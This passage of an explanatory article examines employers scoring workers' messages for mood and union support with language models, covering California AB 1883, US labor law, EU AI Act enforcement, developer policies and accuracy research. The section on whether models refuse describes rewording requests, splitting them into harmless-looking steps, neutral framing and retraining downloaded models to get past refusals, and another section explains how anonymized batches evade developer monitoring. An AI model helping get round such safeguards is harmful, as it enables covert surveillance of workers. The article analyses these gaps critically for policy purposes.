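Until July, AB 1883 also included a provision that would have forbidden employers from using surveillance tools to infer information about workers engaging in legally protected activity, such as organizing a union. That provision would have covered case 4, the union guess.

The California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) lists examples that the bill's author, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, cited in support of the bill. Whole Foods used predictive analytics to map stores at high risk of unionizing, and Google reportedly had a system that alerted management to internal meetings with 100 or more employees. Perceptyx, which analyzes employee surveys, claimed it could produce a "union vulnerability index".

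The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, also argued that emotion recognition is unreliable and can be biased, for instance when it mislabels some people's way of speaking as "aggressive". The group Oakland Privacy said that how people feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of". It added that California's consumer privacy law doesn't cover public employers or many small companies.

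Business groups objected that a security camera can't turn itself off during a strike, and that an employer's servers will probably store any company emails in which employees discuss protected activity. These were reasonable objections to the original ban on tools that "identify" workers engaged in protected activity, but they were weaker once the April amendments limited the ban to inferring such information, because storing an email about a union meeting doesn't involve inferring who supports the union.

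The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also objected to the emotion ban because they wanted to allow software that detects unsafe driving or flags inappropriate behavior toward customers. Much of this could remain legal, since software can detect hard braking or a racial slur without inferring what the person felt. Public employers worried that the definition of surveillance tools was broad enough to include Teams and Slack. The County of Fresno said the bill could make it harder to respond to threats of workplace violence.

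The author agreed to the cuts in response to concerns that the bill was too broad. The ban on inferring union activity might have been vulnerable in court anyway. Under the US Supreme Court's 1959 decision in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, states generally can't regulate conduct that the NLRA arguably protects or prohibits.

In a statement in the August analysis, Bryan still said that the bill covered inferences about the "likelihood of unionizing". The legislature had removed that part in July, so the statement is wrong about the enacted law.

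### Spying on organizers under federal law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) gives most private-sector employees the right to organize, join a union and act together over their working conditions. Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to interfere with those rights. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, decides whether an employer has broken this rule, and federal appeals courts review its decisions. The NLRA doesn't cover supervisors, independent contractors, farmworkers or government employees, but California has separate labor laws for farmworkers and public employees.

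Employers can violate section 8(a)(1) by watching employees organize, or by giving them the impression that they are being watched. To decide whether an employer gave that impression, the Board asks whether a reasonable employee would conclude from what the employer said or did that it was monitoring their union activities. If a manager tells a dispatcher, "I hear you've been busy in the union chat", the dispatcher might reasonably conclude this even if the manager had only overheard gossip.

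In a leading case from the 1990s, National Steel and Shipbuilding videotaped union rallies outside its San Diego shipyard, saying it wanted evidence in case of misconduct. The National Labor Relations Board found that the company lacked a good enough reason to expect any, and that taping workers at a rally tends to intimidate them. That made the taping illegal, whether or not the company punished anyone or inferred their emotions. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998.

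Employers may still notice what happens openly in front of them, and they may monitor their own email systems for ordinary business reasons. In *Purple Communications* (2014), the Board said such monitoring is lawful if the employer does "nothing out of the ordinary", which rules out increasing it during a union campaign or focusing it on union activists. The Board later overturned the decision's main holding, which gave employees a right to use company email for organizing, but the distinction between routine and targeted monitoring comes from older cases.

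A harassment filter that scans every message and happens to flag one about a union meeting is probably lawful. Telling a language model to rank employees by union support, however, is targeted monitoring, because the employer is searching its email system for protected activity.

The National Labor Relations Board's rules on polls also weigh against guessing which workers support a union. Under *Struksnes Construction* (1967), an employer that wants to poll its workers about a union must generally use a secret ballot, explain a legitimate purpose and promise not to retaliate. A score of 70 out of 100 beside a worker's name gives the employer an estimate of how that worker would vote, without any of those protections.

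### The 2022 memo and its withdrawal

In October 2022, the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, issued a memo on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. The general counsel decides which cases to bring to the Board, so such memos affect employers' legal risk, but they don't change the law.

Part of Abruzzo's memo restated existing law. For instance, employers may not introduce new monitoring in response to organizing, or use technology they already have to discover it. The memo also proposed a new test:

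1. The Board would look at all of an employer's monitoring and management practices together. It would presume a violation if they would tend to prevent a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity.
2. The employer could respond that its practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need. The Board would weigh that need against employees' rights.
3. If the employer's need prevailed, it would still have to tell employees what technology it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances required secrecy.

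This test could have covered mood scoring unrelated to unions. If employees know that software scores every complaint, they may stop complaining to each other about their shifts, and organizing often begins with such conversations.

The Board never adopted the test. In February 2025, the acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo along with many others from Abruzzo's term. No later memo seems to have replaced it, so the position is roughly what it was before 2022. Under the older cases, employers still may not target organizing for surveillance, but there is no general presumption against intensive monitoring.

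### The same email, scored twice

A language model scores the invented message from earlier, "Great, another reorg. At least the union rep answers my emails," at −0.6 for mood and 70 for union support. In California, the employer violates AB 1883 by calculating the mood score, regardless of purpose. AB 1883 doesn't cover the union score, because supporting a union isn't an emotional state, but calculating that score probably violates the NLRA, in California and in the rest of the country. If the employer is in Texas and isn't responding to any organizing, calculating the mood score alone probably violates neither law.

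The table assumes that the employees work in California, that the NLRA covers them, and that the employer has no safety reason for the scoring.

| Test case | AB 1883 | NLRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Department's average mood, from text | Probably forbidden if the software scores individual messages | Usually allowed, unless the employer uses it to find or respond to organizing |
| 2. Each person's mood, from text | Forbidden | Same as case 1 |
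| 3. Each person's loyalty, from text | Forbidden if the software infers emotions to produce the score | Depends on what lowers the score and what the employer does with it |
| 4. Each person's support for a union, from text | Not covered, unless the software infers emotions along the way | Probably forbidden |
| 5. Each person's mood, from voice | Forbidden | Same as case 1 |

Like OpenAI's policy, AB 1883 refers to "an individual's" emotional state, so whether it covers Case 1 also depends on how the software calculates the average.

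An employer can violate the NLRA by using the loyalty score even if nobody mentions a union. Suppose the dispatcher with a score of 31 had complained about overtime in a group chat where several drivers were planning to raise it with management. That is protected activity, and the employer probably couldn't lawfully dismiss the dispatcher for it, whether a manager read the complaints or a model flagged them. If the dispatcher complained only about their own hours, the NLRA probably wouldn't apply. The joke about joining a competitor isn't protected either.

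California will also restrict how employers act on such scores. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day as AB 1883. SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using other relevant information. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have prohibited using automated systems to discipline workers for unionizing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The NLRA already forbids disciplining the workers it covers for unionizing.

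A prediction about union organizing is hardest to judge when it doesn't identify individual workers. An employer might use staff turnover and pay to predict which warehouses' workers are likely to organize, without reading any messages. That involves much less surveillance of protected activity than case 4, and the employer could plausibly defend it as ordinary business planning. If the employer instead bases the prediction on what workers wrote to each other about a union, it has still searched their messages for organizing, even if it reports the results by warehouse.

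## Who enforces these bans?

National authorities enforce the AI Act's bans, and each developer enforces its own usage policy. As of early December 2026, no authority seems to have fined an employer or vendor under the workplace emotion ban. In the closest case, an Italian regulator issued a warning under data protection law about software that looks for stress in Slack and Teams messages.

### Complaining to a national authority

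Every EU member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products sold in the country follow EU rules. It can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop a banned practice. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to this authority. A union or a colleague could therefore complain, as well as the employee whose voice or messages the software scored.

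This right is weaker than its GDPR equivalent. A data protection authority must tell complainants within three months how their case is going, and they can sue the authority if it doesn't. The AI Act sets no such deadline. But the Commission Guidelines say that people can also rely on the Act's bans directly in national courts and ask for an injunction.

Finding the right authority may take some effort. In Denmark, the digital agency supervises the bans on inferring workers' emotions and on social scoring, while the data protection authority supervises those on biometric categorization and crime prediction, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A Danish call-center agent whose employer scored their mood from their voice would therefore complain to the digital agency. A colleague whose employer guessed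 their union membership from emails would go to the data protection authority, because the GDPR covers that kind of inference.

### How high the fines can go

The AI Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €35 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 7% of turnover above that. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

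For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A startup with a turnover of €4 million that sold a banned scoring tool could be fined at most €280,000.

The same €2 billion employer could face other fines for the same software:

| What the employer breaks | Maximum fine | Cap at €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| One of the AI Act's bans | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
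| The GDPR's basic principles or its rules on sensitive data | €20 million or 4% | €80 million |
| The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |

These are maximum fines, and an authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. It would therefore count in an employer's favor that it had relied on the Commission's published view of text.

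The Act's rules on fines took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the original bans. The 2026 amendments added two more bans, which started to apply on 2 December 2026 and carry the same maximum fine (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### How many countries have a working authority?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and many missed the deadline. In March 2026, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. By 17 June, according to the tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organizations that test high-risk systems. Another 12 had appointed one of the two, announced their plans or proposed legislation, and six had designated neither.

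A later count looks much better. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as of 1 September, and classed Bulgaria as the only EU country with arrangements still undefined. Some countries had made progress over the summer, but the two counts also measure different things, because Cabas Arráiz counted individual bodies, of which a country can have several, and included some not yet on the Commission's lists.

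Neither count shows how many authorities have the staff and legal powers to investigate an employer. Cabas Arráiz lists Italy among the countries that divide enforcement between existing regulators. But the Italian government was still preparing the decree on those regulators' powers in July 2026, as shown by Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), the national data protection authority's opinion on the draft. Nine is a reasonable figure for countries with a complete set of authorities in mid-2026, but fewer may have been ready to handle a complaint about emotion inference.

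The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may open infringement proceedings against member states that fail to designate an authority. This possibility puts pressure on governments but doesn't help an employee who wants to complain now.

### Italy's warning about stress scores from Slack

Data protection authorities have moved faster, partly because they already existed. Hungary's authority acted against Budapest Bank's voice analysis in 2022, and Italy's has since dealt with a tool that analyzes text.

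Myndoor, a small company near Milan, makes a plug-in for Slack and Teams that uses AI to estimate an employee's stress from the wording of their messages. The employer pays for it, but each employee decides whether to turn it on, and only the employee sees their personal result and suggestions. Employers could also ask for a weekly report on the average stress level. Myndoor produced this only if at least ten employees were using the plug-in, and on Teams it covered the whole workforce instead of single departments. Managers could view the report but not download the data behind it.

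Garante Privacy opened an investigation after press reports that public bodies were using Myndoor's software, and inspected the company in June 2025. It found that only one employer had ever received a report, and that this employer didn't have enough information to identify anyone from the figures. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026) therefore found no violation and imposed no fine. But the authority formally warned Myndoor that future reports would probably break the GDPR and Italian law, because it couldn't rule out that some employer would identify individuals. It told Myndoor to prevent employers from learning anything about their employees' stress, even indirectly.

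The warning weakens the case for department averages (test case 1). Even with a ten-person minimum, a sudden rise in average stress may be easy to trace to whoever is going through a difficult time if the company has 12 employees and everyone knows which two refused the plug-in. The authority said the risk depends on the size and makeup of each workforce, so no fixed minimum would be safe everywhere.

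Much of the reasoning is specific to Italy, where employers may not collect information irrelevant to someone's work. Breaking that rule can be a crime. The authority considers the rule to cover an employee's emotional state, including stress. An employer also could not defend the reports as preventive medicine, because the company doctor is responsible for that at work.

The authority also cited the AI Act's emotion ban as confirmation that employers must not receive such inferences. Myndoor's plug-in analyzes only text, which the European Commission considers outside the ban, and the authority didn't discuss this difference. The decision is weak support for the broad reading of the ban. Italy has made its cybersecurity agency, not Garante Privacy, the main market surveillance authority for the AI Act, and the formal warning relies only on the GDPR and the Italian privacy code. PPC Land's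 *Italy warns AI startup* (2026), an English account of the case, wrongly includes the AI Act among the laws behind the formal warning. Still, an employer can't assume that every regulator will follow the Commission in excluding text.

In its decision, Garante Privacy approved of the arrangement in which employees choose whether to use the plug-in and employers get none of their data. It expressed no view on whether the stress estimates are scientifically reliable.

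### Who is responsible: the model's maker, the vendor or the employer?

A vendor might build a tool on another company's general-purpose model and sell it to a call center, which uses it to score how angry its agents sound. Section 2.7 of the Commission Guidelines sets out different expectations for the model's provider, the vendor and the call center.

- **The employer** is responsible for its own use of the tool and must not bypass the safeguards that a provider has built in.
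- **The vendor** breaks the ban by selling a tool made for inferring workers' emotions, even before a customer starts using it. If it sells a tool for analyzing customers, it should take reasonable steps to keep employers from turning it on their staff, such as ignoring the agent's audio channel by default.
- **The model's maker** should build in safeguards against misuse that it can reasonably foresee, as far as these are feasible and proportionate, as well as excluding banned uses in its terms.

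The authority could fine the employer for using the tool even if the vendor had promised to compensate the employer for any losses. Terms forbidding use on employees would not help the vendor much if it advertised mood scores for call-center agents in its brochure.

The model's maker is the hardest to hold responsible, because nearly any capable language model can guess how a writer feels. OpenAI tells its EU customers that it has "certain technical safeguards in place" but that it expects customers to obey the law too, which matches how the Commission divides responsibility.

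The Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and fine them up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers concern the makers' own duties under the Act, so the Commission can't use them to fine a call center for how it uses a model. That remains a matter for national authorities.

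### How developers enforce their policies

Until November 2022, developers had to register their applications with OpenAI, which checked them before launch. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and began looking for violations after launch, using automated and manual methods. Under the current policy, services that resell direct access to OpenAI models need approval in advance, but companies that build a model into their own product don't. A vendor can therefore launch a tool that scores employees' loyalty without asking OpenAI first.

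Anthropic has a Safeguards Team that monitors how customers use its models. The team can act on suspicion alone, and it can warn customers, slow down or limit their access, or close their accounts. A customer who opens a new account to get around a ban breaks another rule. Anthropic also runs automatic safeguards that can block an answer as the model produces it, but Anthropic says a block doesn't in itself mean that the customer broke the policy.

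For an employer whose HR software depends on one model, a suspension could be more disruptive than a modest fine, and it can come much sooner. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

Both companies can make exceptions. When OpenAI considers one, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to follow the rules. An approval covers only that partner and that use, so a vendor with permission to study stress among pilots couldn't offer the same tool to banks. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. It also offers adjusted safeguards for some cybersecurity and life sciences work, but these don't help an ordinary company that wants to monitor its staff.

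### Why an employee can't enforce the policy

An employee whose company uses Claude to score their mood usually can't sue to enforce Anthropic's usage policy, even if they can show that the scoring breaks it. The policy is part of a contract between Anthropic and its customer, and in most legal systems only the parties to a contract can enforce it. There are exceptions for contracts meant to give an outsider that right, but a court would need evidence that both companies intended this, and business contracts often expressly rule it out.

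The employee can report the misuse to the model's developer. OpenAI says it provides a simple way to do so, and Anthropic accepts reports of harmful outputs by email. The developer then decides whether to act, and it has a commercial reason to be patient with a large customer. The employee may not know that the software exists or which model it uses.

The policy can still be useful as evidence. A works council could point out in negotiations that the model's maker forbids the practice, and an employee with a GDPR claim could use the same fact to argue that the employer should have known it was risky. But the employee's legal right comes from the GDPR or another law, such as AB 1883 for an employee in California.

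### What a developer can't see

A developer can act only on uses it notices, and scoring the mood of employees' messages can be hard to notice. Suppose an employer sends a model 50,000 short messages a month without the employees' names, each with the instruction "Rate the mood of this message from −1 to +1". The requests look much like those from a shop sorting its customer reviews. The employer's software matches the scores to employees afterward, on a server the developer can't access. A request to "list the ten people most likely to support a union" is much easier to recognize.

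How the employer gets access to the model also matters:

| How the employer uses the model | What the developer can check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account with the developer | Requests and answers, for as long as the developer stores them |
| Account with zero data retention | Automatic checks may run during the request, but there is little to review later |
| Through another company's cloud | Depends on what the cloud company shares |
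| Downloaded model on the employer's own machines | Normally nothing |

Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Businesses have good reasons to ask for this, including the privacy of the employees whose messages they send. But it also removes the record an investigator could use to look for patterns over several months, and scoring people is easier to recognize from a series of requests than from a single one.

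Downloaded models are the largest gap in developers' enforcement. An employer that runs one on its own servers can keep the developer from seeing how the model is used, and some policies, such as Mistral's, don't cover this use at all. A market surveillance authority could still inspect those servers to enforce the law.

### Will the model refuse?

The model itself may refuse to score employees, which would stop the employer before any regulator or developer noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document on how their models should behave, including limits on what a business can instruct them to do.

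The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes between operators, the businesses that set Claude up for a task, and users, the people who talk to it. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users, but they can't turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should refuse to help with illegal actions against users, including unauthorized data collection. If an employer gave its staff a Claude assistant and secretly told it to report anyone who sounded disloyal, the employees would be users, and Claude should refuse if the reporting was illegal.

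In most message scoring, though, Claude analyzes employees' emails without ever talking to the employees, so the rules protecting users don't directly cover them. Claude should still take their interests into account, and the constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh. Under the constitution, Claude should also give operators the benefit of the doubt when an instruction plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but less so the more harm the instruction could do. Claude would probably agree to report the general mood of a set of messages, but it should be much more reluctant to name union supporters.

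OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's fundamental rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models. It lists mass surveillance and persecution among the severe harms the models should never facilitate. One employer's search of its own Slack workspace may be too small to count as mass surveillance, but punishing the organizers it found might be closer to persecution.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but models don't always behave that way. *The Model Hears You*, for example, found incomplete safeguards, but it studied voices, so it is limited evidence about whether a model would pick out organizers, leakers or critics from their messages. To measure that, researchers would need to give a model the same staff messages with different instructions, from an open request to identify union supporters to a neutral request to rate "team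 alignment", and compare how often it refused.

The neutral version matters because a model, like its developer, can't tell that the writers are employees, or what will happen to those with low scores, unless the prompt includes this. Without that information, little in the request would lead the model to refuse. An employer whose first request fails can reword it or break it into harmless-looking steps. Deliberately getting around a refusal breaks both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, but the rules can only be enforced if someone notices the violation. An employer with a downloaded model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

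## How accurate is message scoring, and what does it do to workers?

Language models are fairly good at recognizing the emotion that readers see in a message, but worse at telling what the writer felt. When software looks for something rare, such as leaking, most of the people it flags are innocent, even if it is a good detector. The few studies of workers under emotion monitoring describe stress, hidden feelings and complaints that people no longer put in writing. Some of these effects occur whether or not the software is accurate.

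### The research on faces

Recital 44 of the AI Act cites no studies, but its doubts about emotion inference closely match those in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues of research on the common belief that people's faces reliably show what they feel. According to Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*, the researchers reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that a scowl or a smile can express different emotions depending on the situation, the person and the culture. Barrett said that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. Software that looked for scowls would miss most anger and would flag people who were just concentrating.

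Later findings are mixed. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that, of 13 emotions, they showed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. But *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces therefore carry some information about feelings, but that doesn't mean software can tell what a particular employee is feeling at a given moment.

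*I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, a small office study, compared a face-reading tool's results with the diaries that 15 people at a technology company kept for a day. Adding information about the work context raised the agreement between the tool and the diaries to at most 58.6%.

None of this research tested written messages. Software might do better with text than with facial expressions, because an employee can state an emotion outright, as in "I'm furious about the new shifts".

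### Recognizing emotions in text

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) describes a contest in which teams built software to detect emotions such as anger, fear and joy in short texts. The organizers scored entries by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when software misses an emotion or finds one that isn't there. It gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. The best systems scored 0.823 on English.

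That is a good result, but the organizers counted an answer as correct if it matched what readers thought the writer felt, without asking the writers.

Longer texts with mixed emotions are harder. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from 2024 on 4,731 short stories, asking which of eight emotions the main character felt. The best macro-F1 was about 0.51, or 0.54 after a statistical correction for emotions that tend to occur together. One model, Gemma-2-9b, answered 83% of the individual yes/no questions correctly, a figure a vendor could truthfully advertise, but it got all eight right for only 25% of the stories.

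Newer and larger models would probably do better. But the three English teachers who labeled the stories agreed with each other only moderately, so many stories may have had no clear right answer.

### What readers see and what writers feel

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 American social media users submit 729 of their own posts and label the emotions in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labeled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labeled the posts.

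The models had a macro-F1 of 0.40 against the authors' own labels, compared with 0.32 for the readers who resembled the author and 0.28 for the other readers. When the models predicted an emotion, the author had chosen it only about 38% of the time, averaged across the emotions. Giving the models the author's demographics helped only slightly.

Choosing among 28 labels is harder than choosing among six, so the 0.40 isn't directly comparable to the 0.823 from the contest. More than half of the posts also contained images, and all five models are now old. But the human scores suggest that part of the problem is the text, which may not contain enough information to tell what the author meant. They also cast doubt on human review as a safeguard, because a manager who rereads the messages behind a mood score may misread them too, unless the manager knows the employee well or asks them.

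A 2026 contest came closer to what an employer would want to know. Service-industry workers in the US answered "How are you feeling?" with short essays or lists of words, and rated how pleasant and how energetic they felt. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used GPT-5 to predict those ratings from the text. Its predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.667 for pleasantness and 0.554 for energy, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even the pleasantness predictions left more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

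The conditions were also unusually favorable. The workers were writing about their feelings, which people rarely do in routine work emails. For some workers, the model could see earlier entries along with the workers' own ratings, which an employer normally doesn't have. Models leaned toward extreme answers in preliminary tests, so the researchers told the model to pick the weakest rating that the text supported. An employer who simply asks for a number from −1 to +1 probably wouldn't think to add that instruction.

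Averaging a month of scores reduces some errors but not others. If the software misreads one gloomy joke, the mistake has little effect on an average that includes 200 other messages. But if it misreads an employee's normal style, such as short, blunt sentences, that employee will look unhappy every month.

### Sarcasm, dialect and second languages

Most people would notice the sarcasm in "Great, another reorg," but a stranger may not realize that a dry joke between two colleagues is a joke. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Oprea and Magdy that examined the difference between the sarcasm authors intend and the sarcasm readers perceive. Software trained on readers' labels learns to detect only the sarcasm readers perceive.

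The 2025 contest also shows how much accuracy can vary with the language or variety that someone writes in:

| Language or variety | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 0.849 |
| English | 0.823 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.683 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.674 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 0.548 |
| Emakhuwa (spoken in Mozambique) | 0.325 |

These differences aren't purely due to dialect, because the organizers took the texts from different sources and had more training examples for some languages than for others. But an employer that ranks a multilingual workforce on a single mood scale will still partly be ranking how well the software handles each language.

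The contest didn't test people writing in a second language, which is common in international companies. Software could plausibly label "Send me the file today" as irritated when the writer just hasn't learned the politer English phrases, but these results can't show how often that happens.

### Five leakers among 5,000 employees

Even very accurate software has trouble picking out a few people among thousands. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 5 of whom are leaking documents, and its software catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. Both percentages are invented, and they are optimistic given the results above.

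The software flags four of the five leakers. It also flags 2% of the other 4,995 employees, which is about 100 people. Roughly 96% of the approximately 104 people flagged are therefore innocent.

The result is very different when the software looks for something common. The second column below assumes that it looks for unhappy employees, with the same error rates, and that 1,000 of the 5,000 are unhappy.

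| | Leaking | Unhappiness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees it is true of | 5 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 4 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 100 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who belong on the list | About 4% | About 91% |

A vendor could describe the leak detector as 98% accurate because it classifies 98% of employees correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

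A security team could reasonably use the list to decide whose downloads to check, if the check is brief and leaves no mark on anyone's record. A person on the list has about a 1 in 26 chance of being a leaker, up from 1 in 1,000, and checking 104 people is easier than checking 5,000. But being on the list doesn't justify dismissing or even confronting anyone. For half of the people on it to be leakers, the software could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of innocent employees instead of 2%.

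Running the software every month makes things worse. If it made its mistakes at random, it would wrongly flag about 1,075 people at least once in a year. It would more likely keep flagging many of the same people, such as those who write bluntly, and their managers might take the repeated flags as confirmation that the software is right.

When software flags someone as a union supporter, it is more likely to be right, because union support can be common. If 40% of a warehouse's workers want a union, software with these error rates would be right about nearly everyone it flagged. The main danger is then that the list would be accurate enough for the employer to use against those workers.

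### What workers have reported

Employers rarely publish details of how they monitor emotions, so Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, analyzed 86 US patent applications from 1998 to 2020 that mentioned inferring the emotions of workers or job candidates. Text was the most common input, in about 40 of the applications, slightly ahead of speech and well ahead of images of faces. Some of the proposed systems would monitor how employees reacted to company policies or try to detect workers who intended to commit fraud. Several looked only for negative emotions. One application suggested that an employer could use the results for "laying-off underperforming employees".

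Almost half of the patent applications didn't describe their training data, which makes it hard to judge whether the systems would work. The applications also show what inventors hope to sell rather than what employers use.

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers in 2021 for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions or other inner states. The other nine imagined that their employer had added such software to its existing monitoring. The software used on the six mostly analyzed voices and faces, so the study is indirect evidence about text.

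The workers regarded their emotions as private, and some compared them to medical information. A social worker said she didn't mind surveys, because she could choose whether to answer, but objected to software that would "see how I'm writing things". A call-center worker described constant worry. A customer service representative whose software prompted her to sound more cheerful said it "drains the snot out of" her.

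Some workers changed their behavior. A teacher controlled her face and lowered her voice during remote lessons so that the software wouldn't reveal that she disagreed with a lesson plan. At the call center, employees complained to each other about the monitoring only in person, to avoid leaving a digital record. If message scoring has the same effect, employees will stop writing down the kind of complaint the employer says it wants to hear.

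The same call-center worker said that everyone felt obliged to sign a consent form because their jobs depended on it. A healthcare aide said that a colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain the negative emotions the software had found, and later left the organization. This account is secondhand. Software could cause this kind of harm even when its readings are accurate.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are. *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analyzed written answers from 395 US adults who had read scenarios in which an employer inferred emotions from their faces, or from what they said or typed and how they said it. All the scenarios gave potentially helpful purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early, but 32% of participants said they saw no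 benefit to themselves. About 16% thought the software might detect a health problem early, but people who saw benefits also feared misdiagnosis, discrimination or losing their jobs. Some expected to fake their emotions or quit.

The researchers deliberately included extra people of color, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness, so the 32% isn't a national estimate. Most of the answers are also about monitoring that respondents only imagined, and people might get used to it in practice.

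Workers don't object to all monitoring. In the survey for *My Privacy for their Security* (2022), 68% of respondents did not agree that they were concerned about privacy when using their employer's security software. The question was about security software in general, not emotion scores, so people may accept a program that scans for viruses and still object to one that scores their emotions.

Tech Brew reports that emotional surveillance is reaching more white-collar jobs, where much of the work is writing. None of these studies compared employees whose messages are scored with similar employees whose messages aren't, so the size of the effects is unknown.

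### Why employers want the scores

Employers have four main reasons for scoring messages, and the evidence supports some better than others.

People who are harassed in messages may be afraid to report it, and software can find the messages without waiting for a report. But the software needs to recognize insults and threats rather than the sender's feelings, because a threat can be written calmly and an angry message can be a fair complaint.

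A company may accept a hundred false alarms to catch one serious data leak, because a leak can cost it so much. Innocent employees bear part of the burden of those false alarms, and the software still misses some leakers.

**Burnout.** Early help with burnout could benefit employees as well as the company, as some people in Corvite and colleagues' survey recognized. But scoring messages may be a poor way to predict it. In a second part of the 2026 contest, teams had to predict how the service workers' feelings would change. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best results using only the workers' earlier ratings of themselves, without the text. The organizers' simple formula, based on the previous rating, also became less accurate when they added information from the text. An employer that wants to predict morale might therefore learn more by regularly asking employees how they feel.

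**Early notice of discontent.** An annual survey can miss months of misery in a department, and an exit interview comes too late to keep the employee. A department's average sentiment score could reveal a bad manager sooner. Unhappiness is also common enough that the base rates are favorable. But people who know about the scoring may write more cheerfully, just as the teacher made her voice more cheerful, and the average would then be less informative. Keeping the scoring secret would avoid this, but European data protection law normally requires employers to tell staff.

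### Should the bans cover text?

Evidence about the accuracy of message scoring and its effects on workers is more relevant to whether a ban should cover text than to the legal dispute over whether the EU's ban already does.

Supporters of a wider ban can point out that the harms workers describe come mostly from an employer judging their feelings, whatever data the employer uses. Öznur Uğuz, a researcher at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, argues that emotional surveillance can undermine people's autonomy by interfering with how they decide and behave. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Uğuz on Emotional AI Surveillance and the EU AI Act* (2026) calls for an "all-encompassing regulation" of AI that infers emotions. Employers can also easily get around a ban limited to biometric data by transcribing a call and scoring the words.

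One argument for treating text differently is that people choose their words, while their voices and faces can reveal feelings they want to hide. Employees can write a polite email while furious, and a text-based score will often miss the fury. But this protects only employees who know about the scoring and are willing to watch their wording all day, and it doesn't cover messages they wrote before the employer bought the software.

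A ban on inferring emotions from text could forbid too much, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses would if read literally. For instance, a filter for violent threats may need to detect rage. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by banning a use instead of a capability, as California did in AB 1883. Emergencies are harder to handle, because an employer might want software to detect that someone is suicidal, and an exception for that could become an excuse for scanning everyone's messages for depression.

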